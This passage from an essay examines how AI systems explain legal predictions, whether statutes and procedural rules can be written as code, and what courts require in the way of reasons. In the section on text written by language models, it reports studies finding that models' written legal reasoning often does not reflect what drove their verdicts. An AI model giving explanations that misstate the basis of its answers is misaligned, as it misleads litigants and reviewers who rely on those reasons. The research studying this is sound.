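Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) used this method in *ILDC for CJPE* on about 35,000 Indian Supreme Court judgments, after deleting the closing part that announces the result. The judgments were too long for LIME, and other scoring methods picked out only a few words or short phrases. So the researchers hid one block of 512 tokens at a time, then hid single sentences within the blocks that had favoured the predicted outcome, and kept about 40% of the sentences in each of those blocks.

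Five legal experts, a law professor and his students, predicted the results of 56 of the cases and marked the sentences that explained their predictions. Their average accuracy was 94%, compared with 78% for the best model on its full test set. The text that both the program and an expert chose made up 59 to 83% of the shorter selection, but only 32 to 33% of all the text that either chose. The lower figures are more informative, because a program that keeps a lot of text will cover most of a short selection. Malik and colleagues conclude that the program and the experts explain judgments very differently.

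Even the overlap that they found may be partly due to outcome leakage. The most influential blocks were at the end of the judgments, where, as Malik and colleagues point out, the court usually gives its rationale, so the program may have learned to recognise when a court has already reached its decision. Researchers could now repeat the comparison on a larger scale, because *Vichara* (2026) describes an Indian test set of 3,044 appeals with experts' explanations.

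Experts also disagree with one another. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to highlight the words that bore on each alleged violation in 40 Strasbourg cases, which gave 76 pairs of a case and an article. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

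A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two experts agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.24, while the models' most influential words matched the experts' at only 0.09 to 0.12. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised their macro-F1 from about 76 to 81, but their agreement with the experts barely changed. This fits the earlier finding by T.Y.S.S and colleagues that a model can start relying on different passages while its scores stay almost the same.

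The experts told Xu and colleagues that they may have marked the same facts but interpreted them differently. A highlighted passage therefore does not show how the fact leads to the outcome, even when a lawyer chose it.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested faithfulness and legal value separately. They trained a model to detect violations in Strasbourg cases (F1 of 0.77) and used two methods to select passages. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that preserves the model's prediction and whose removal damages that prediction. ISR tries several scoring methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

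To measure faithfulness, they checked how far the prediction survived when the model saw only the selected passages, and how far it fell when the passages were missing. Higher scores are better on both tests:

| Passages chosen by | Prediction survives on passages alone | Prediction falls without them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

A legal expert then read only the selected passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. For MaRC, the passages from seven cases neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one, and for ISR this was true of nine. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or stray dates. A second expert, working independently, had chosen whole paragraphs that told the story in order. MaRC selected more text than she did, 5,183 tokens compared with 3,959.

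The fragments may be what the model used, in which case MaRC's explanation is faithful and the model is at fault. But the evidence that the model used them is mixed, because a method scores better if it selects more text. When Namazov and colleagues removed equal amounts of text for every method and retrained the model, neither MaRC nor ISR came first. Ten cases is also a small sample, though a larger one would hardly change the expert's objection to the fragments.

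### Similar cases

A system can also point to past cases that resemble the new one. It turns each case into a list of numbers and ranks the past cases by how close their numbers are to the new case's. This resembles arguing from precedent, but the ranking does not show which similarities matter legally. For example, if two claimants both file late on day 100, one after a coma and the other without an excuse, their case files are very similar but their results are opposite.

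Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Logic Rules as Explanations for Legal Case Retrieval*, add rules to the ranking. Their system represents the Chinese provision on theft as

theft = steals much private property OR steals much public property OR steals repeatedly

and shows which conditions the new case shares with the old one. They describe the explanations as faithful because the rules are part of the system. Yet the final ranking also includes a score from a neural network, and the rules do not explain that score.

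HYPO, an early program that argued from precedents, treated the differences between cases as part of the argument. Santosh and colleagues describe its method as a short debate. One side cites the precedent that shares the most factors with the new case. The opponent points out a difference and cites a counterexample, and the first side then tries to distinguish that counterexample.

Language models have had difficulty judging which differences between cases are significant. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang and Gray, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering on comparing cases described by their factors. The models were good at finding the differences. Their accuracy was 65% to 92% when they analysed how the other factors supported each difference, but only 11% to 34% when they judged which differences were significant. They also used more computation on wrong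 answers than on right ones. Stronger models have appeared since, but the order of difficulty is plausible because the significance of a difference depends on the purpose of a rule.

A list of similar cases does not show what caused a prediction if the system searched for the cases afterwards. When Valvoda and Cotterell traced which training cases had influenced their models, they found almost no match with the precedents that the judges had relied on.

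### A solver's trace

A solver can list every rule and fact it used, so its trace faithfully records the derivation. In a hybrid system, where a language model supplies the facts, the trace does not explain how the model arrived at them. For Ms Hale, the trace would include the statement that nothing had prevented an earlier filing, but not the evidence for it.

Santosh and colleagues add that derivations of this kind justify a position without giving any argument against it. A Dutch case described in Verheij's *Artificial intelligence as law* (2020) shows why counterarguments matter. In 1967 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands had to decide whether the inscription "The Netherlands disarm" on a tower was an offence under a provincial landscape regulation. The court accepted that the inscription could breach the regulation, but held that the regulation was not binding because it conflicted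 with the constitutional freedom of speech.

A solver that had only the regulation would have derived an offence through valid steps, but the dispute was about whether a sign on a tower counts as speech and which rule should give way. A trace can record the answers to those questions if somebody has already written them into the rules, but it does not include the reasons for those answers.

### Text written by a language model

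A language model can write an explanation that reads like a judge's opinion, but the reasoning in it may not have caused the answer, even when the model writes it out first, as many do. Researchers test this by changing something the explanation presents as decisive and checking whether the answer changes.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) changes the legal authority in a question to test whether the verdict changes too, using seven models that anyone can download. For example, a model is asked whether prison staff violated Article 8, on private life, by reading a detainee's medical letters without his consent, and then whether the same facts violate Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed with the authority much less reliably. In 30 Strasbourg cases, five general-purpose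 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed 31 to 59% of their verdicts when the authority changed, and 14 to 23% when only the wording of the question changed.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because an applicant can lose under both articles, in which case the correct answer is the same for both. The results on ContractNLI, which tests what contracts imply, are clearer. In 12 of the 30 cases, the two contractual obligations had different right answers, so a model that applied them correctly would change its answer. The models did so in only 50 to 67% of these 12 cases. They changed their answers in 43 to 50% of all 30 cases, so they must also have changed several answers that should have stayed the same.

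This is evidence that the answers depended only loosely on the clause the models cited. It does not prove that the models reached their answers on other grounds, since a model that applied the clause but misread the contract would produce the same pattern. The models were also wrong in 23 to 42% of the ContractNLI cases they answered, and 12 cases per model leave a wide margin of error.

In another part of the study, the models had to choose which of five legal holdings fitted a passage from a US judgment. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the precedent in the passage with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice in at most 22% of cases. This is weak evidence against the models, because a lawyer could usually choose the same holding from the surrounding text without knowing the name.

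Sadhu and colleagues also read the models' provisional verdicts from their internal states at the end of each sentence. Every model named the article before its verdict settled. But the instructions required an authority to be named, and the models usually did so in the opening sentence, so the order is weak evidence of what caused the verdict.

In a 2026 study of American tort cases, Venkateshwar Jambula changed the facts and checked whether models revised the importance they gave to each factor. They did so for moderately typical factors but not for the most typical ones. Outside law, Wenkai Li and others tested nine models on seven benchmarks and found that the answer a model was internally leaning towards matched its written answer at only 61.9% of the steps.

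A well-written analysis is also a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression. The court asks in turn whether the state interfered with expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was proportionate. Three senior law students compared the model's analyses of 22 cases with the court's and rated how thoroughly they covered these steps.

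| Instructions to the model | Thoroughness, out of 5 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on how to reason | 3.95 | 82% |
| A legal expert's description of the steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| The court's official guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always answer "violation" | n/a | 77% |

The expert's description improved the analyses but not the predictions. The gap between 77% and 82% is a single case, which is too small to show that better reasoning makes predictions worse. The study does show that readers can be fairly satisfied with analyses whose conclusions are no more accurate than always giving the same answer.

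The ratings also cover only the published analysis. GPT-5.4 used between about 1,700 and 3,550 tokens of internal reasoning per case, and its provider returned either a brief summary of that reasoning or no summary. Raina and colleagues compare the hidden reasoning to a court's undisclosed deliberations.

### Judges who find their reasons afterwards

Given that comparison, one could defend the models by arguing that human judges also decide first and look for reasons later. Volokh says this about findings on witnesses and the use of discretion, and the war crimes experiment supports him. The defendant's character influenced the judges' decisions, but their written reasons left it out, which makes those reasons unfaithful by the standard researchers apply to language models.

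Aletras and colleagues offer weaker support. Their model predicted outcomes better from the factual background in a judgment (76% accuracy) than from the section on the law (62%). They link this to legal realism, the view that judges in hard cases respond mainly to the facts and less to legal doctrine. As they acknowledge, the court writes the account of the facts, and 360 of the 584 judgments had no section on the law.

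The reply shows that many human opinions would also fail a strict test of faithfulness, but this doesn't make a program's explanation any more informative. Reasons that judges find after reaching a provisional conclusion can still affect the result. Verheij describes a legal decision as a theory that judges build and test. They begin with provisional versions of the facts, the rules and the conclusion, and revise all three in discussion until they fit together. A judge who begins by wanting to help Ms Hale must write something about the 90 days, and if she can't find a defensible way to do so, she may change her mind.

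A program could work this way if its written reasons constrained its answer. Whether they do has to be tested, and the constraint seems weak in the models that Sadhu and colleagues studied. A program that fixes the result before writing its opinion cannot work this way unless a later step sends the result back for revision.

Programs are easier to test than judges, however. Researchers can give a program the same file hundreds of times, change one fact and measure the effect, whereas a litigant cannot have a judge decide her case again as if she were a different person. The war crimes experiment compared different judges, so it showed a pattern across the group but not which judges the defendant's character had influenced.

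### What a published reason does

A published reason is useful even if it isn't what led the judge to the decision. Suppose a tribunal rejects Ms Hale's claim, stating that she missed the 90-day deadline by filing on day 100 and that nothing had prevented her from filing earlier. Her lawyer can check the dates and appeal if the tribunal misread them. Scholars can argue that the deadline is too short, and the legislature can extend it.

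The reason also affects later cases. If the same tribunal accepts another claim filed on day 100 without an excuse, the employer can cite Ms Hale's case against it. The claimant whose deadline passed while the court's website was down can argue that her case is different because the outage prevented her from filing. Dutch law schools still teach the case about the tower for its reasoning. Later parties can't cite or distinguish a SHAP score or a list of 20 words in this way.

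A language model can write a reason of this kind, and lawyers can examine it as they would a judge's. But someone must hold the model to that reason in its next decision, for example by giving it the earlier opinion along with the new case file or by comparing the two decisions afterwards.

Publishing a judge's or a program's reasons does not expose influences that the reasons omit. An appeal court reading the opinions from the war crimes experiment could not have detected the bias.

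## Whether statutes and procedural rules can be written as code

A solver can justify a result in law only if its rules match the law. Researchers have tried to write such rules since the 1950s, and their best-known attempt concerned British citizenship.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983, a student, Fariba Sadri, spent two months translating about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, without help from a lawyer. The Act had taken effect that January and created several new classes of citizenship. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) estimate that the whole translation has about 500 rules. They ran about 150 of these rules on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

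They chose this Act because most of it consists of definitions and because the courts had not yet interpreted it. Section 1(1), for example, becomes a rule like this, where ⇐ means "if":

x is a citizen ⇐ x was born in the UK on date d AND d is 1 January 1983 or later AND on d a parent of x was a citizen OR was settled in the UK

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To find out whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen, the program checks each condition in turn and prompts the user for any missing fact. On request, it displays the rules that led to its answer.

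The first version of a rule was often wrong because a later section changed what the rule had to record. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, and a man counts as a father under the Act only if the child is legitimate. A man can therefore become a parent after the child's birth, so "is a parent of" had to become "is a parent of, on this date" in every rule that used it. Sergot and colleagues see no alternative to this trial and error when the legislation already exists.

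The rule on abandoned babies caused the most trouble. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". In Prolog, NOT means "cannot be proved", which programmers call negation as failure. If the program used this NOT to decide whether the parents fail to qualify, it would refuse citizenship to a child the section protects, because it cannot prove that unknown parents qualify. The actual program avoids this by looking for positive evidence that each parent does not qualify, and only after both have been identified.

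The work also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents are later found and neither qualified, the program withdraws the child's citizenship, but the Act has no provision for this. Sergot and colleagues therefore suggested that drafters could test rules this way before a law takes effect.

Sergot and colleagues left out case law, most decisions at a minister's discretion and the meaning of vague phrases such as "good character". For these phrases the program gives a conditional answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL objects in its review that only courts and tribunals can settle what such a phrase means, so a user who supplies the answer may get it wrong. Sergot and colleagues never intended the program for real use and tested it on a limited number of cases, so it is evidence that a statute can run as a program but weak evidence of how accurate such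 a program would be.

### The late claim in formal notation

The same method works on the two rules of the invented employment statute. The first makes a dismissal unfair if the employer shows no fair reason for it:

unfair ⇐ dismissed AND NOT fair reason

The second sets the time limit, with its exception:

inadmissible ⇐ filing date − dismissal date > 90 days AND NOT impracticable

A third rule, which the statute leaves implicit, connects them:

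claim succeeds ⇐ unfair AND NOT inadmissible

Given Ms Hale's two dates, the program counts 100 days and finds no obstacle. It derives that her claim is inadmissible, so the last rule fails.

The result depends on what NOT means. If "NOT fair reason" meant that no fair reason exists, Ms Hale would have to prove this, though only her employer knows why it dismissed her. If it means that the employer has not proved a fair reason, the condition is met when the employer says nothing. The second reading, which favours Ms Hale, is correct because the first rule uses the word "shows".

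The second rule does not settle who has to prove that timely filing was impracticable. Suppose another claimant files on day 100 and blames an illness, and the medical evidence leaves the tribunal unable to decide whether the illness prevented an earlier filing. The result then depends on the burden of proof:

| Tribunal's finding | Claimant must prove the obstacle | Employer must prove there was none |
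|---|---|---|
| An obstacle prevented filing | Admissible | Admissible |
| Nothing prevented filing | Inadmissible | Inadmissible |
| The evidence leaves it open | Inadmissible | Admissible |

An ordinary if-then statement covers the first two rows, where the two versions agree. Lawyers often read "unless" as placing the burden on whoever relies on the exception, which would support the first version. A programmer who does not know this convention may choose either version without noticing that there was a choice.

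### PROLEG and the burden of proof

Courts must decide cases even when facts are uncertain. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) therefore describes the burden of proof as a way to manage this uncertainty, and warns that a system would undermine procedural justice if it decided on insufficient evidence without applying that burden.

Japanese judges spent decades working out a theory of which side must prove each condition in the civil code. Ken Satoh, a computer scientist who went to law school in Tokyo to find uses for logic programming, turned this theory into a legal programming language. *PROLEG* (Satoh, Asai and colleagues, 2011) presented the language as an alternative to plain logic programming, which lawyers had found hard to understand.

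A PROLEG program keeps general rules and exceptions in separate statements:

conclusion ⇐ condition 1, condition 2, …
exception(conclusion, E)

The party who wants the conclusion must prove every condition. The exception blocks the conclusion only if somebody proves E, so the burden falls on the opponent. Satoh, in *PROLEG*, a set of lecture slides, shows that the pair is equivalent to one Prolog rule:

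conclusion ⇐ condition 1 AND condition 2 AND … AND NOT E

PROLEG therefore cannot derive anything that Prolog could not. Its advantage is that a lawyer can see from the layout who has to prove what. If claimants must prove impracticability, the dismissal example becomes:

claim succeeds ⇐ dismissed
exception(claim succeeds, fair reason)
exception(claim succeeds, late)
late ⇐ more than 90 days from dismissal to filing
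exception(late, impracticable)

The last line is an exception to an exception, so the burden returns to the claimant:

| Statement | Who must prove it | Ms Hale | Claimant in a coma until day 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | Claimant | Proved | Proved |
| Fair reason | Employer | Not proved | Not proved |
| Late | Employer | Proved | Proved |
| Impracticable | Claimant | Not proved | Proved |
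| Result | | Claim fails | Claim succeeds |

Satoh's own example has the same structure. Alice agrees to buy a property from Bob, then cancels the contract on the ground that she is a minor. She cancelled only because Bob threatened her, hoping to sell to somebody else at a higher price. To claim the property, Alice proves the agreement. Bob responds by proving the cancellation and her age, and Alice then proves the threat. The threat defeats the cancellation, so the contract stands.

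PROLEG now contains about 2,500 rules, mainly on contract law, including some from Supreme Court cases. Law graduates checked them against the multiple-choice questions of the Japanese bar exams from 2009 to 2022. Satoh applies PROLEG only to the last of three stages in a lawsuit, after the court has found the facts and matched them to legal concepts, for example by deciding whether an illness made filing "impracticable".

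### What else procedural rules need

The burden of proof can fall on opposite sides in cases that look alike. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) compares a doctor whose patient suffered harm with a woman who shot a robber. In the example, the doctor is liable unless she proves that she was not negligent, while the prosecution must prove that the woman did not act in self-defence. If the evidence on negligence and self-defence is inconclusive, the doctor is held liable and the woman is acquitted.

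The required strength of proof also varies. A civil court usually decides which version is more likely, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) therefore attaches a standard of proof to the conditions of a rule, so that a program can find somebody liable for damages but acquit them of a crime on the same evidence.

Parties can also establish a fact by leaving it undisputed, which is the point that Boven and colleagues' system missed in one of the Dutch insolvency cases. A rule for this concerns the status of a fact in the proceedings:

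established(x) ⇐ proved(x) OR (alleged(x) AND NOT disputed(x))

According to *KRAG Framework for Enhancing LLMs in the Legal Domain* (2024), PROLEG has predicates for providing evidence and admitting facts. A program given only a summary of the facts cannot use these predicates, because the summary usually leaves out who disputed what.

Procedure also imposes duties, such as replying to a claim within 28 days. Code has to distinguish "the employer must reply" from "the employer replies", because the duty still exists when the employer breaks it. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) coded Australian copyright provisions in a language that marks obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The language can also add a second duty, such as paying a penalty, that arises when somebody breaks the first.

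That language writes an exception as a second rule with the opposite conclusion and then ranks the two:

r: filed ⇒ admissible
s: late ⇒ NOT admissible
s > r

If both rules apply, s overrides the other. Without the ranking, the program reaches no conclusion about admissibility. This is safer than picking a conclusion at random, but it is useless to a tribunal until somebody supplies the ranking.

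### Choices the legislature did not make

Section 1 does not state when a person becomes a citizen, so Sergot and colleagues had to decide. They chose the moment of birth, or for abandoned babies, the moment somebody finds them. Coding the 90-day limit also requires deciding whether the day of the dismissal counts, whether a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to Monday, and which clock to use in judging whether an online form arrived before midnight.

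Even a speed limit leaves room for choice when it is written as code. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote software to issue tickets from the recorded speeds of one car on a commute of about an hour. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. If a sensor records the speed every second, ten minutes above the limit could count as one offence or 600. The programmers agreed on the limit and the speeds, but the limit does not define where one offence ends and the next begins.

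The coder must also choose how to handle open-textured terms such as "impracticable". The program can ask a person each time, or the coder can write rules of thumb from past cases, such as that hospital treatment excuses lateness. Sergot and colleagues warn that these rules are not guaranteed to cover every case. For example, a rule that mentions only illness would miss the website failure.

Writing a vague term as a yes-or-no condition can also change its meaning. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) used GPT-5 to draft rules for Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article lists the grounds for lawfully processing personal data, including consent, which people must give freely. GPT-5 wrote that consent is not free if a company requires it for a service that does not need the data. Legal experts objected that the GDPR presents such a requirement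 as one consideration among others, and that how strongly it counts against free consent depends on the case.

The experts also criticised the model for limiting the ground of "vital interest" to a person's life or physical integrity, because they thought the ground might include property. This objection is weaker, since Recital 46 of the GDPR describes the ground as protecting an interest essential for someone's life, which supports the model's reading. A reviewer who corrected the rule would be choosing between two interpretations, and the finished program would not show that choice.

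### How far separate coders diverge

Witt and colleagues measured how similarly people encode the same law. Three legally trained research assistants separately encoded provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. They started with exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting in the first week, and encoded different sections in the second, after a two-hour meeting in which they agreed on names for the key terms. The researchers then removed differences in formatting and wording, and compared the files again.

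| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, with agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.9% | 38.7% |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because they compare the form of the rules. One coder used a single term for research or study where another used eight. "IF A OR B THEN C" also counts as different from the two rules "IF A THEN C" and "IF B THEN C", although the results are always the same. With three coders and different sections each week, the experiment cannot show precisely how much the meeting helped.

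Two encodings of the same provision can differ in a way that matters. The exclusive right to rent out a work on a sound recording does not apply to computer programs. One coder wrote this as a single rule with "NOT computer program" as a condition, and another wrote a general rule with a stronger exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues regard both as sound and the single rule as more straightforward. But in this language, a rule applies only once all its conditions are established. If nobody has settled whether a work is a computer program, the single rule does not grant the right but the general rule does, so the two versions place the burden of proof on different parties.

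Comparing the decisions two versions produce avoids some of these problems. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law as trees of yes-or-no conditions. Another language model matched conditions with the same meaning across trees. A solver then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees gave opposite answers.

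Two versions of the late-claim rule illustrate the method:

version A: inadmissible ⇐ late AND NOT impracticable
version B: inadmissible ⇐ late AND NOT (impracticable AND filed promptly once the obstacle ended)

The solver would report that the two versions differ when a claim is late, an obstacle existed and the claimant did not file promptly afterwards. Both versions give the same answer for the claimant who woke from a coma on day 95 and filed on day 100. If she had waited until day 300, only version B would have rejected her claim. A language model turns such a combination of facts into a short story for a lawyer to judge.

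Vernie and Grabmair found that trees with mostly matching structures still gave different results on many cases. On Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, the models split evenly over whether police may use a system that categorises people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators also disagree about this, so part of the divergence comes from the law. Another part may come from the matching, which Vernie and Grabmair could test for consistency but not for correctness. A wrong match can create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

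No answer key can settle all such disputes, because in some countries only judges can interpret a provision authoritatively, and only when it comes before them in a case (*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs*, 2025). Coders are also poor judges of their own work. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), participants who built legal software did not recognise the errors in it.

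### Robodebt

In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients using a calculation that had no legal basis. Australian law sets these payments by what a person earns in each fortnight. The scheme instead took a person's income over a longer period, often a whole year, from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights.

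| | Income in each fortnight on benefit | Correct payment | Total for 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $600 | $7,800 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $150 | $1,950 |

She received the correct amount, $7,800, but the averaged figures produce a debt of $5,850. The method is accurate only for people whose income hardly varies, and many people claim benefits because their income has changed.

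The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. The government lacked evidence of what recipients had earned each fortnight, and they had to find old payslips or bank statements to avoid a debt. A program that followed the statute would have treated the fortnightly income as unproven and found no debt.

A class action over the scheme ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. These findings make it hard to accept Witt and colleagues' claim that officials encoded the legal errors inadvertently.

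Translating the statute into code more accurately would not have been enough, because the officials did not set out to translate it. The case is stronger evidence about institutions than about whether statutes can be written as code, but it also shows that a program can be consistent and run without faults while applying a rule that no legislature made.

### Catala and code beside the statute

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented the programming language Catala in 2021 as a way for lawyers to check code against the law. A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with the code for each article directly below it. A programmer and a lawyer write the code together, article by article. If officials had written the Robodebt calculation this way, the line dividing a year's income by 26 would have appeared directly below a provision on fortnightly income.

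Catala also arranges general rules and exceptions the way statutes do. The code for a later article can add an exception to a general rule without changing the earlier code. If two exceptions apply at once and nobody has ranked them, the program stops with an error, so somebody has to make the choice openly. Merigoux and his co-authors tested the language on French family benefits and found a mistake in the official calculator.

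Keeping the text and the code together does not help when the meaning depends on a source outside that text, such as a court ruling or another Act, because a lawyer who reads only the article above the code will miss it too.

Coders can also record their interpretations. Witt and colleagues had their coders put an asterisk on every term that needed human judgment. For the late claim, a useful record would show that the program places the burden of proving impracticability on the claimant, cite the ruling that supports this interpretation, and identify who chose it. Ms Hale's lawyer could then challenge the interpretation itself. Vernie and Grabmair's method would help find choices that nobody recorded, because a lawyer would review only the cases on which several versions disagree. It would miss a mistake that all the versions share.

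Another reply is to leave the vague terms to people. If the program asks about impracticability in every late case, a person can decide the case of the claimant affected by the website failure, even if nobody foresaw website failures. This does not help when the written rules omit an exception. It also works less well if the claimant must answer the question herself, since she may not know how courts have interpreted the term.

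Merigoux (2023), in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, argues that a program loses much of its usefulness if coders leave out the vague parts, but may become impossible to run or maintain if they keep adding legal practice to it. He thinks researchers have delayed useful tools by trying to cover everything at once. This trade-off is less severe for a program that only handles the dates and the burden of proof. Such a program would be of little use in disputes about impracticability, but it would catch the deadline that the learned model in the late-claim example missed.

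### "Rules as code" programmes

Some governments want to write the code and the text of a new law together instead of translating old statutes into code. COHUBICOL quotes a definition of "rules as code" as drafting rules in languages that computers can read and use. Advisers to the Australian and New Zealand governments have promoted the idea, and Denmark has adopted rules for "digital-ready" legislation.

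The argument for writing statutes as code while drafting them is that the drafters could then settle questions that a coder would otherwise answer alone. If a drafting team had run section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act as a program, it might have noticed the question of whether an abandoned child remains a citizen when the parents turn up, and the legislature could have decided it.

Merigoux objects that these programmes ignore the separation of powers by bringing lawmakers, administrators and the people subject to the law together to write both the rules and the means of enforcing them. The separation exists because these groups' interests may conflict. The objection is strong if the code becomes binding or officials treat it as final, but weaker if the legislature debates and enacts only the text and courts can still hold that the code misinterprets it. Even then, most people would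 never challenge the program's answer in court, so its interpretation would usually prevail.

### Where formalisation has worked

Tax law has the longest record of practical use. France calculates income tax with a program, and researchers have designed a language, M++, to describe the provisions of its tax code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) explains that M++ is meant to follow the structure of the tax laws clause by clause and its clean design makes it easier to prove a calculation correct.

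Language models can now do much of this work for tax forms. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) turned each calculated box on a US tax form into a small function. A language model wrote the functions from the official instructions and rewrote any that gave a wrong value on sample returns. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had written separately. The table shows the share of returns with no mistakes.

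| Model | No program, with web search | Program written in one pass | Program revised with general feedback | Program revised box by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | n/a | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Having a model write a program and revise it against examples worked much better than having it fill in the return directly. Revising box by box helped GPT-5.5 greatly, but the two Claude models did better with general feedback, so the perfect score is due more to GPT-6 than to the new method. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but the scores for programs are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 returns, and the scores without a program are multiples of 2%, which fits 50. The two sets of scores may therefore cover different returns.

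The saving could still be large. Han and colleagues note that Direct File, the US tax agency's own filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. But Han and colleagues translated the forms and instructions, which carry less legal authority than the statute. Agency staff had already interpreted the law when they wrote them, so the result does not show that a model could formalise the tax code.

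Family benefits, citizenship by birth and the commercial contracts that Sójka and Kowalczyk tested have also been formalised successfully. They too depend mostly on dates, amounts and defined categories, and the facts are often already on record. PROLEG extends formalisation to Japanese contract law, but only after a court has found the facts and matched them to legal concepts. Formalisation has been least reliable for provisions such as consent under the GDPR, where the legal question is how much weight to give a circumstance.

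Procedural law contains both provisions that can be written as code and provisions that require human judgment, sometimes in the same sentence. A program can easily apply a deadline and a burden of proof that a court has settled to every claim. A person has to decide whether an obstacle to filing excuses the delay and, if courts have not settled the question, who must prove the obstacle.

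## What courts and legislatures require

Even if a program counted Ms Hale's 100 days correctly, the tribunal would have to explain to her why she lost. Courts had to give reasons long before predictive systems existed, and recent AI laws also require keeping a person in charge and disclosing what a program did.

### What a court must explain

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial without mentioning reasons, but the Strasbourg court has long held that a fair trial requires courts to give reasons for their decisions. In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), it added that a court need not answer every argument in detail.

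*Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994) shows the minimum reasoning a court must give. A landlord had sued to end a tenant's lease, and the tenant replied, among other things, that the landlord had sued too late. The Spanish appeal court ordered the eviction without mentioning the time limit. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6, because the argument would have decided the case if correct and so needed a specific reply. Without one, nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

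A judgment for Ms Hale that discussed only her employer's silence would fail this test if the employer had raised the 90-day limit. But the test concerns the text of the judgment, not how it was produced, so a program's draft that dealt with the deadline could pass. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Strasbourg court also accepted that juries may give no written reasons, provided that other safeguards let the accused understand the conviction.

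The US Constitution imposes no general duty on judges to explain their decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process requires officials who stop a person's welfare payments to state their reasons and indicate the evidence, though not to write a full opinion. For judges, the duty comes mostly from statutes and procedural rules. A federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must set out findings of fact and conclusions of law separately, and one who sentences an offender must state the reasons in open court. Appeal courts, however, often uphold a judgment in a single line.

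### De Oliveira on reasons as part of judicial power

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, thinks the duty to give reasons limits how far courts may automate. According to the abstract of *The AI Judge* in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), reasons are part of what makes a decision an exercise of judicial power. On his account, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification that is specific to the case and open to review, and can defend it. Statistical systems cannot supply that justification, however accurate they are overall, because they produce correlations.

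He proposes a "Motivated Adjudication Continuity Standard" ("motivation" is the usual word for a judgment's reasons in Romance-language legal systems). Under this standard, a program may support a judge as long as the reasoning that a person wrote remains the act with legal force. A judge could use software to find rulings on "impracticable", but could not sign a program's rejection letters unread. The difficult case is a judge who reads a program's draft, agrees with it and signs. Judges already sign drafts by their clerks, so the standard must depend on whether the judge can defend the reasons, and an appeal court cannot tell that from the signature.

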